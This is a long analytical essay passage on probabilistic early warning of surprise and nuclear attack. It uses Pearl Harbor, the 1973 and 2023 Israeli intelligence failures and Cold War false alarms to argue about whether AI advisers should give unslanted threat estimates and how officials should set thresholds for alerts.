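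The model nevertheless gives an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack and well over the two days they assume the response needed. It does so because they count a missed attack on Oahu as 100,000 times as harmful as an alert. By the simple threshold rule, that ratio justifies an alert at a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Someone who thought putting the fleet to sea was a hundredth as harmful as losing it would have needed a probability of 1%. On 5 December the model's probability of an attack within four days was about half that.

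Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that they chose the values for each harm themselves, "justified only by the authors' sense of history". They searched the papers of the period and found no comparison between the harm of an attack and the harm of sending the fleet to sea. Their model also assumes that war will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption was reasonable in the Pacific in late 1941, but in an ordinary year it would make any adviser far too quick to warn.

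The example is compatible with the case for unslanted estimates, but it shows that officials have to state how they weigh false alarms against missed threats. An analyst in 1941 who wanted to leave that judgment to her superiors would have found that they had never stated one. She would also have had more than one superior, since Admiral Stark and General Marshall ran separate services. In an earlier talk, *Revisiting Pearl Harbor with Probabilistic Early Warning*, Blum described the analyst as an adviser who doesn't completely know the decision-maker's preferences. The published model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the two agree.

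With software, the natural remedy is for officials to state before a crisis how they weigh false alarms against missed threats and how much lead time they need, so that the adviser can use this to decide when to interrupt. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model already keeps these figures separate from its probabilities. An admiral who disagreed with the 100,000 could change it and get a different alert date without altering any probabilities. If the developers had instead inflated the probability of an attack on Oahu to produce an earlier warning, the admiral could not have adjusted the alert date this way.

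The model's output would not have shown that its starting probabilities were wrong. The model required about 14,000 numerical judgements, most of them filled in by rules of thumb, and it still rated Manila Bay as by far the most likely target. An unslanted estimate is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. Whether an AI system can give reliable probabilities for such rare events is a separate question.

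### Choosing what to report

One objection is that no summary is neutral. A system that fuses satellite, radar and intelligence data could produce thousands of probabilities an hour. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Somebody must choose what goes on the first page, and that choice depends on a judgment about what matters.

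The Pearl Harbor figures show how the choice of ranking can change which target comes first. Manila Bay was nine times as likely a target as Oahu, but Blum and Paté-Cornell treat a missed attack there as only a tenth as harmful. A list ranked by probability would put Manila Bay well ahead, while a list ranked by probability multiplied by harm would put Oahu first, by 0.095 to 0.086. Both lists use the same honest estimates, but an official with time to read only the top line would see a different target on each.

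Labels cause a similar problem. Intelligence agencies have traditionally sorted warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous". In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that this practice gives policymakers a false sense of security. Anyone who labels a warning as still ambiguous has applied a threshold, and an official who receives only the label can't see where that threshold was.

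A numerical estimate can leave out just as much. Agahi points out that telling whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. The false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up on a live American warning computer, is an extreme case. Because the tape supplied the sensor data of a real attack, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that an AI system combining all the early-warning sensors would almost certainly have reported one. Its estimate would have been wrong without being slanted. The people on duty would have needed to know that it rested on sensor data alone, so that they could look for evidence elsewhere.

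These are good reasons to distrust a percentage given on its own, but they don't justify slanting it. Officials can agree in advance on a fixed list of events and time periods, such as a missile attack within the next hour, and have the adviser give a probability for each one in every report, along with its main sources and the base rate it used. Outsiders can then dispute what is on the list and, at least for the more common events, check the probabilities against what happened. That check is much harder if the developers have shifted the probabilities by an unknown amount.

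### Officials who want to be told what to do

A president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to ask for a probability and a cost ratio, but some advocates of military AI would offer much more. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes proposals for software to help commanders choose their response to an attack, which might give hurried leaders a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. In his essay on the nuclear balance, Kimball also warns that such menus may neglect "creative, human-centered solutions". A menu that lists only strikes favours striking even if the software recommends none of them.

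If officials have set their thresholds beforehand, the adviser can answer quickly without adding values of its own. It might report a 30% probability of attack and note that this exceeds the official's thresholds for raising the alert level and dispersing forces. That is a recommendation, but it relies on the official's own judgment of how bad a false alarm or a missed attack would be, and the official can disagree because the adviser also gives the estimate. However, the thresholds may be years old or set by a predecessor with different views, and officials may find that they care about different things once a war looks likely. It is sensible to let them change the thresholds during a crisis, though few would under that much pressure.

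This seems a reasonable compromise for raising an alert level or moving aircraft, because the harm from an outdated threshold is limited and officials can reverse the decision. Nuclear use is different, and several specialists would exclude AI recommendations from those decisions altogether.

### Whether a model should recommend nuclear use at all

A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, calls it "perilous" to use AI even as decision support for a possible nuclear launch. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) urges nuclear-armed states to agree on a moratorium on integrating such systems, citing the opacity and unreliability of large language models. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, considers current language models unfit for the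 nuclear domain, partly because operators may be unable to tell why a model recommends an action.

Promises of human control may not rule out such recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader's final decision would satisfy the promises. The article adds that it is unclear whether "the loop" in these promises includes assessing warnings or recommending operations.

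Separating probability from cost gives a further reason for a ban. A recommendation to launch implies a judgement about how many deaths from a mistaken strike would be as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, and no developer has the authority to make that judgement. The argument doesn't extend to estimates, so someone could accept it and still want a model's opinion on whether missiles are coming.

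Some critics would refuse that as well. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries that a model's output could reach a president through ordinary intelligence reports without anyone mentioning its source, and that a real crisis would leave no time to ask. At a minimum, he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help to develop nuclear options. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues instead that the US military should integrate language models in this field as long as no computer makes the decision to use the weapons.

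More reliable models could weaken Shanahan's objection, but the objection to recommendations would remain even if the estimates were excellent. A ban on recommending launch is harder to write than it looks, however. Suppose the rule forbids a model to recommend launching but lets it recommend waiting, as many supporters of restraint would like. Officials would get used to hearing "wait" whenever the evidence was weak. If the model then gave no advice, they would probably conclude that the attack was real and that they should launch. To prevent this, the model would have to never advise for or against a nuclear response, and always give the same list of estimates in the same form.

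## The case that a lean toward restraint is itself dangerous

Officials who read the same list of estimates every day tend to relax when the numbers are low. Low estimates left Israel unprepared for surprise attacks in October 1973 and October 2023, although its intelligence services had collected a good deal of evidence both times. The services discounted that evidence because of a theory about the enemy and because earlier alarms had not been followed by attacks, though nobody had deliberately tilted them toward doubt. Opponents of a lean toward restraint fear that developers would deliberately build the same habit into an adviser.

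### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Their armies had massed along the front lines on an unprecedented scale, and Israeli military intelligence had received numerous warnings, but on 5 October it still rated war as "low probability" or even less. Its director, Eli Zeira, did not conclude that war was coming until about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, and he expected it to start at 6 p.m.

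The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed a theory that officers called "the conception", which held that Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to hit Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts therefore decided that Syria was deploying its troops defensively and Egypt was holding an exercise. Zeira had also promised the army enough notice to call up its reserves. The army relied on this promise so heavily that it had no detailed plan for stopping a surprise attack on both fronts with regular forces alone. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* rejects this account and accuses the commission of an anti-intelligence attitude.

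Zeira's testimony supports at least part of it. Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports that he told the commission Egypt had made similar moves in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. He said that an officer who sees this "for the fourth time" takes it for a drill. He later compared the problem to choosing between two parrots. One predicts war every day and the other predicts peace, and the second has been right for thousands of days.

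Three build-ups without a war are a reason to lower the estimate, but not by much. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from past cases, assumes no initial idea of how often build-ups lead to war. After three that did not, it gives the fourth a 1 in 5 chance. Someone who started at 1 in 10, and held that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten past cases, would now say 1 in 13, or about 8%. The parrots make the chance look far smaller because they count ordinary days, when there was usually no army massing at the canal.

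Even an 8% chance of war would have justified a closer look. From Sunday to Thursday, Colonel Menachem Digli asked Zeira two or three times a day to switch on special listening devices in Egypt. Zeira refused until midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the war began. Digli did not expect a war either, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to use everything available.

### October 2023

Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), which summarises an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. The military called the plan "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed it thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces and would not carry it out soon. Two or three junior analysts disagreed. In September 2023 the military set up "red teams"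 to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but the teams largely endorsed those assumptions.

Those assumptions resembled the ones of 1973. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* describes a belief that Hamas did not want a large war and would not start one without Israel noticing. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was about 70 attackers crossing in two places. About 5,000 crossed on 7 October, and the attack killed nearly 1,200 people.

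On the night before the Hamas invasion, Israeli officers received at least five warning signs, including unusual movements of Hamas rockets and the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. The Shin Bet dismissed the SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. Officers explained away the other signs in much the same way, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Commanders did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers guarding the border, and 157 of them died in the fighting.

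The comparison with 2022 may have misled officers. Zitun reports that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays that autumn. If the earlier SIM cards were part of those preparations, officers were treating a postponed attack as proof that the signal was harmless. Hamas also planned to attack at Passover in 2023. By some accounts, it called that attack off after noticing changes in Israeli deployments, and the Israeli military recorded a false alarm. Zitun instead reports that Hamas called it off because it wanted its elite force better prepared.

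Israeli investigators disagree about how visible the attack was. One of the military's own inquiries found that nobody had detected any sign of it in advance. A later review, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, concluded that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The account could still change, since critics of the government were still waiting for a state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

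### Correct warnings that look false

Attacks are often postponed, and a spy who correctly reported the original date will then seem to have been wrong. *Strategic Warning*, Grabo's declassified article on the timing of attacks, cites a study of 162 operations with a planned date, about 44% of which started late. In 1939 and 1940 a German officer, Hans Oster, told the Dutch nearly every date Hitler set for attacking them. Hitler reportedly postponed the offensive in the west 29 times. When Oster gave a week's notice of the real attack, the Dutch did not alert their forces.

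If developers train an AI adviser on past crises and label each warning by whether an attack followed, most of Oster's reports will count as false alarms, and the system will learn to give too little weight to an excellent source. A warning that worked because the enemy saw the defender getting ready and gave up would also count as a false alarm. Training on such labels will make the system's estimates of the chance of attack too low, and adding a lean toward restraint would lower them further.

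Grabo's article also weakens the argument for waiting for one more signal. The most visible preparations, such as moving divisions and stockpiling supplies, may finish weeks before an attack. The last steps are easier to hide, so there may be fewer signs in the final days, or even an apparent lull. The Gaza border was unusually quiet on 6 October 2023, which reassured the officers there. A second sensor can check a missile alert within minutes, but officials watching an army across a border may never get a better signal than the one they have.

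Scholars of surprise attack disagree about whether better detection would help much. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* found that the relevant signals in 1941 were scattered among government agencies and buried in noise. The book's foreword blames "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on familiar dangers. Betts's *Surprise Attack* argues that intelligence services usually warn political leaders, but that the leaders don't believe them. His 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* adds that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent such failures.

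The Israeli cases fit Betts's view unevenly. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), says that many intelligence officers saw the danger in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A study from IDA, an American defence research institute, puts more weight on the junior analysts and border sentries who did warn in 2023. If Betts is right, lowering an adviser's threshold for warning will achieve little, because leaders who disbelieve the warnings they already receive may well disbelieve additional ones.

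A longer historical record seems to favour more warnings. In INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2024), the researcher Azar Gat lists 13 twentieth-century wars and invasions that began with an attempt at surprise, and finds that every attempt succeeded. However, an attacker who goes ahead only when the defender looks unready will nearly always succeed. The list also leaves out build-ups that ended quietly, so a government can't use it to estimate how many false alarms it would have to accept to catch the real attacks. Gat also cites an exception from this century, when American intelligence publicly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and missed the date by only two days.

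### An opponent who knows about the lean

In the earlier bell-curve example, an official who responds to any reading above 2 catches half of all attacks. If developers make the adviser understate the odds of an attack by a factor of five, the official will respond only to readings above 2.8 and will catch 21% of attacks. A lean toward restraint does more harm if the enemy knows about it.

An opponent could hide some of its preparations, so that the readings during an attack centre on 1 instead of 2. It would then escape detection 84% of the time without the lean and 96% of the time with it. The opponent could also work out how much to hide. If the adviser runs on a commercial language model, the opponent may be able to buy access to the same model and test which preparations the model dismisses.

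Opponents can also manufacture false alarms. For about a year before North Korea invaded the South in 1950, American intelligence received roughly one report a month giving a date for the attack. Grabo suspects that North Korea or the Soviet Union planted most of them. Such reports would also mislead an adviser with no lean if it learns from experience. An enemy can instead exploit an adviser that leans toward alarm by staging exercises until the defender can no longer afford to mobilise. An opponent can exploit any predictable rule, although a hidden attack is usually the greater danger for a country as small as Israel.

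### When firmness deters and when it provokes

Predictable restraint may also encourage an opponent to press harder, depending on what the opponent wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so concessions encourage it to demand more and firmness stops it. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each takes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Firmness then frightens the opponent into arming or mobilising, which seems to confirm the original fear.

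The two models therefore recommend opposite policies. Let s be the probability that the opponent is an expansionist of the first kind. Suppose that a firm response lowers the chance of attack by a if it is, and raises the chance by b if it is not. Firmness makes an attack less likely overall when

s × a > (1 − s) × b.

If firmness lowers the risk by ten percentage points with an expansionist opponent and raises it by five with a frightened one, it is the safer choice whenever s, the probability that the opponent is expansionist, is above one third. If the two effects are swapped, s has to be above two thirds. An adviser trained to recommend the milder response in every crisis in effect treats s as low, whatever the evidence about the opponent.

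In 1941, Stalin made the mistake of trying not to provoke Germany when it had already decided to attack. According to Gat, Stalin saw the German armies on his border partly as a bluff and partly as a defence against him. He sent Germany more raw materials and banned patrols that might look provocative. On the morning of Yom Kippur in 1973, Israel similarly held its tanks back from their forward positions near the canal so that Egypt, which had already decided to attack, would not think an Israeli attack was coming.

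Later in the same war, the United States made the opposite mistake by wrongly believing that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt. This belief helped set off an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, uses the episode to show how a false alarm can start a spiral of escalation.

### Before launch and after it

Acton writes about weapons that might carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, such as many bombers and some Chinese and Russian missiles. A country can mistake a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, or the reverse, either before or after an opponent launches it. Which mistake is dangerous depends on whether the weapon has been launched.

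| Error | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Missed threat: taking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one | A country may overlook a nuclear signal, so that the opponent sends a stronger one, or may attack without realising the danger | Adds little danger, because the nuclear explosion itself would drive escalation |
| False alarm: taking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one | May start a spiral of alerts and threats | May lead to a nuclear launch in reply |

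People who argue for restraint usually have the bottom right-hand box in mind. Acton thinks the period before launch is probably more dangerous, partly because it can last for weeks rather than minutes. During that period, leaders have many options short of nuclear war, so they are more likely to act.

Doubting a threat can encourage the use of force. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba with nuclear warheads. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them to be conventional, and the US military planned an invasion of the island on that basis. An adviser inclined to doubt nuclear threats would have supported this judgement and made the invasion look safer than it was. Training a model to doubt threats is therefore a risky way to prevent escalation, at least in the weeks before a launch. Acton thinks open uncertainty is less likely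 to cause escalation than a confident mistake, but he warns that leaders who are unsure tend to assume the weapons are nuclear.

### Cheap precautions

Supporters of restraint can reply that neither Israeli failure came from reluctance to use force. The precautions that Israel neglected were mostly modest and reversible. The Agranat Commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war, and an extensive one by Friday morning even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Ynetnews reports that the military's inquiry into the 2023 failure found that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing their intelligence sources. An adviser could urge steps like these on weak evidence while being very slow to recommend a strike.

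Israel did take one such step in 1973. Although military intelligence did not expect war, the army sent an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, which raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. During an alert that spring, the army had also moved a reserve brigade's camp forward. Gat credits the two brigades with saving the Golan. The spring alert would usually be counted as a false alarm because it ended without a war, but it left Israel better defended in October.

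The reply is less convincing when a precaution frightens the other side. If a needless mobilisation does a hundredth as much harm as being caught unready, the threshold for mobilising is a 1% chance of attack. If it also has a 5% chance of provoking a war as bad as being caught unready, the threshold rises to about 6%, and a 20% chance raises it to 17%. After three quiet build-ups, the estimates for October 1973 were 8% and 20%. Either estimate would have justified mobilising if the risk of provocation was 5%, but only the higher one would have if the risk was 20%.

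Much therefore depends on what the opponent can see. Switching on a listening device or recalling a battalion commander from leave is unlikely to alarm anyone. Calling up reserves is hard to hide, and dispersing nuclear-capable bombers may look like preparation for a nuclear strike. An adviser can recommend the quiet steps on very weak signs of a threat, but for the visible ones it has to estimate how the opponent will react, often from poor evidence.

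Repeated mobilisation is also expensive. Handel's 1977 article *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* nevertheless advises vulnerable states to mobilise when in doubt, even at very high cost, and warns them not to let frequent mobilisation make them less alert. Israel can't keep its reserves, which make up most of its army, mobilised for long. A standing reinforcement like the one on the Golan is easier to sustain, and it protects the country even when the adviser gives no warning.

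## What false alarms in nuclear early warning have shown about costs

Nuclear forces can also take precautions well short of a strike, and American officers took several on 9 November 1979 in response to a false alarm. Shortly before 9 a.m., computers at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at its backup in Maryland showed a massive Soviet strike, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile crews went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off.

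A technician had caused the alarm by mistakenly loading the training tape mentioned earlier. NORAD took about eight minutes to assess the warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the staff were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that the radar sites reported no incoming missiles. The alarm never got as far as a decision about launching, but an opponent who sees crews readying bombers can't tell that they are responding to a false alarm. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter of the "tremendous danger", UPI (2019) reports.

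### Four more alarms

In 1980 a faulty chip caused three false warnings in ten days. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter, reports that the first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and the second, on 3 June, about 30 minutes. Staff recognised the first at once as an anomaly. After the second, engineers changed the software to catch the error, but the new software did not immediately identify it when it recurred on 6 June. The chip had put 2s in place of zeros, so screens showed 200 missiles instead of 000. Different command posts saw different numbers at different times, which was a good reason to suspect the equipment.

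Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to phone the president about one of these warnings when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, would no longer ready its forces on a computer display alone. It also required either direct sensor data or at least medium confidence from NORAD.

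On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be several American Minuteman missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the infrared sensors. The launch warnings all came from one satellite system, so a single fault could explain them all.

The warning signs that November were real. During Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. The exercise ended a few days later and the Soviet units stood down. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States may have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a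 hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The board thought Perroots had made the right choice, but by instinct. If the Soviet Union had been preparing to attack, that choice would have left American aircraft exposed.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off Norway that looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and it took several minutes of tracking to establish that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, know of no other false alarm that led an American or Russian leader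 to consider an immediate nuclear response.

### From a screen to the president

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) describes how American command posts checked alarms. When a command post detected a possible launch, its duty officer could call a *missile display conference*, in which the duty officers at the four main command posts conferred and checked with the sensor site. If the site had detected nothing, they closed the conference and looked for the fault.

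If the site agreed with the display, NORAD's commander called a *threat assessment conference* with senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order protective steps such as preparing bombers for take-off. The commander then stated high or low confidence in the warning. High confidence led to a *missile attack conference* with the president, which the United States had never held when Marsh wrote.

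By Marsh's estimate, a president facing land-based missiles with a 30-minute flight would have 17 to 21 minutes to choose a response. If the missiles came from a submarine 1,000 miles offshore, the president would have at most two and a half minutes, and none if radar confirmation came late.

Marsh obtained NORAD's own count of conferences.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
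|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Critics of quick-launch policies often cite a more alarming number. *Let's go No-LOW* repeats the Center for Defense Information's figure of 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, of which more than 5% needed a second look. The routine conferences in the table total 17,796, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, roughly in line with the years before. So the larger figure is probably a count of routine conferences. Calling them all false indications of attack is misleading, because NORAD also held routine conferences when changes to its equipment produced odd data, and it recorded every launch it detected, including Soviet tests.

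The 999 conferences on possible threats are a better measure, and only six of them escalated. The number of conferences rose sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. If this is right, the rise is weak evidence about whether the system was getting worse.

Marsh also writes that in all six serious cases the sensor site had no sign of a launch. Documents released since then contradict this, and describe two alarms that a call to the sensor site would not have settled. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon wrongly identified an object in space as a submarine's missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, who wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The March 1980 alarm came from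 real missiles. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the possible path of one missile launched from the Kurile Islands included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Repairs reduced false alarms but did not end them. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, blamed the system's shortcomings on poor management and unsuitable computers. Marsh reports no false alarms after 1980, but the GAO testified in 1985 that false events "have not stopped". Both may be right, since Marsh counts only alarms that reached a threat assessment conference.

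### A second kind of sensor

NORAD's commander could report high confidence only if two physically different kinds of sensor agreed, a rule specialists call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while radars detect a solid object. If sunlight on clouds causes a false alarm from a satellite, the radar therefore shouldn't confirm it.

In the earlier example, each alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, so in quiet times one alert raises the probability to 9% and a second, independent one raises it to 99%. If the second sensor detects no attack, the odds fall by a factor of about 100 and the probability drops to 0.1%. Radars that detected no attack lowered the probability in the same way in 1979.

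The result of 99% depends on the two sensors making their mistakes independently. Suppose that a share c of the first sensor's false alarms comes from something that also sets off the second. Since the second sensor also gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods, it will confirm a false first alert with probability

c + (1 − c) × 0.001.

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause (c) | Probability of attack after two alerts |
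|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

If one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, that is enough to reduce near-certainty to about 50%. It is also very hard to tell whether that share is 1% or 10% from only six serious alarms.

War on the Rocks cites both American computer failures as examples. The training tape produced both the false warning and its apparent confirmation, and calls to the radar sites exposed the error because they bypassed the computer. The faulty chip was in equipment that handled warning messages after they left the sensors, so adding more sensors would not have helped. An AI adviser that receives every feed through one network has the same weakness, however many sensors it draws on.

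### When a crisis counts as confirmation

Tension between two countries can also take the place of a second sensor's warning. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning signs that the Soviet Union was preparing for war. Positive reports from any two of the three justified high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence was already positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. NORAD also worried enough about sabotage to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack.

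It makes sense to believe an alarm more readily in a crisis, because the base rate of attack is higher, but a crisis should count for much less than a second sensor. A crisis would have to multiply the odds of attack by 990 to match the second sensor in the example. That would raise the probability of attack before any alert from 1 in 10,000 to 9%. If each period lasts an hour, a 9% risk per hour would make an attack almost certain within two days, but the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days without one.

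Even a smaller increase in the base rate officials assume is dangerous if it is mistaken. If fear has led them to assume 1 in 100 when the true figure is still 1 in 10,000, they will take a single alert to mean a 91% probability of attack when the evidence supports only 9%. If a second sensor then detected nothing, their estimate would fall only to 9%, so they might keep their forces on alert after an alarm they would have dismissed in calmer times, such as the quiet year when staff doubted the training tape.

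### Two standards of warning

The American military has written different thresholds into its procedures. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. According to the instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot eliminate them.

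Commanders use "assured" warning for missiles aimed at forces in a theatre of war. Short-range missiles arrive within minutes, so the rule is to report them quickly, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has to be "unambiguous". This difference fits the threshold rule, because troops lose only a few minutes if they take shelter unnecessarily, but a president who acts on a false nuclear warning may start a war.

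The instruction also treats a missed missile as a worse error than a false report within theatre warning. An operator who releases a false report must cancel it by data message and by voice, but failing to report a real missile counts as "mission failure". Operators therefore have good reason to report when in doubt, which is probably what theatre commanders want.

In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may cut this to one. That saves very little time but removes a guard against accidental reports when people are most inclined to believe them.

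Hayes worries that errors in theatre warning could spread to strategic warning, because both rely on the same satellites and some of the same ground stations. He also thinks the demand for unambiguous information is "often misleading if not delusional", since real data are usually degraded. Such a demand may tempt staff to leave out their doubts. An AI adviser that reports a 30% chance of attack when the evidence supports 30% would technically violate that demand but give the president more information.

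### Estimating the chance of an accidental war

Marsh used the six serious alarms to compare two policies. Under *launch on warning*, the United States would fire some of its missiles after one kind of sensor indicated an attack. Under *launch under attack*, it would wait for a second kind to confirm the attack before firing. According to the National Security Archive (2019), however, the Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically during the Cold War.

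Six alarms in six years average one a year, so Marsh estimated that under launch on warning, an accidental war could be expected after a year or more. The wait would be longer if the president hesitated or the alarm was found to be false in time.

Launch under attack would require two false alarms that overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed for carrying out a launch order. With a 30-minute missile flight, the second alarm has to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one false alarm a year, the chance of this is

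27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.000051,

and Marsh took the reciprocal, 19,467 years, as a minimum expected wait. For submarine missiles the figure was 58,400 years.

The gap between one year and 19,467 years comes almost entirely from assuming that false alarms are independent. At one serious false alarm a year, if one in a hundred had a cause that produced matching satellite and radar tracks, such an alarm would come about once a century. Shared causes would produce matching tracks more often than coincidence even if they were behind only one false alarm in 19,000. Marsh also assumed peacetime. At the same rate, a 30-day crisis has an 8% chance of containing a serious false alarm, and in a crisis a warning from a single sensor might be enough to act on.

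Barrett and colleagues include crises in their model, which uses a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to produce a large one. In the model, a false alarm causes a war if it leads to a missile attack conference and a leader then orders a launch. In calm times, only an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference can get that far. During a crisis, an alarm from a display conference can too, if nobody explains it in time. The tree also includes terrorist nuclear attacks that look like a missile strike, but these add little to the total risk of war.

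The model multiplies the rate of each kind of alarm by the probability of every further failure on the path to war, then adds the results for all paths. The alarm rates come from the 1977–1983 conferences. For the chance of a US-Russian crisis, Barrett and colleagues use 2% a year as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum. They assume a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from such ranges.

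In this model, the probability that an alarm is still unexplained when leaders must decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the number of minutes they have and y is the average number of minutes staff need to explain an alarm. If that average is 3.5 minutes, about 1% of alarms would remain unexplained after 16 minutes, the model's central figure for how long Russian leaders would have to respond to land-based missiles during a crisis. After one minute, the model's maximum for submarine missiles, 75% would remain unexplained.

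Barrett and colleagues ran one version of their model in which leaders might launch in response to an alarm at any time, and another in which leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis.

| Annual probability of accidental war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
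| Median if both sides keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both sides lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The absolute numbers deserve little trust because nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm. For crises, the model allows any probability from 0 to 1, which averages 50%. For calm times, it in effect applies Laplace's rule of succession to the one known case, Yeltsin's, which gives an average of one third. Also counting Petrov's alarm and the six American conferences would give 10%, while counting all 999 conferences on possible threats would give 0.1%. The calm-time estimate therefore depends on which alarms seem similar enough to count.

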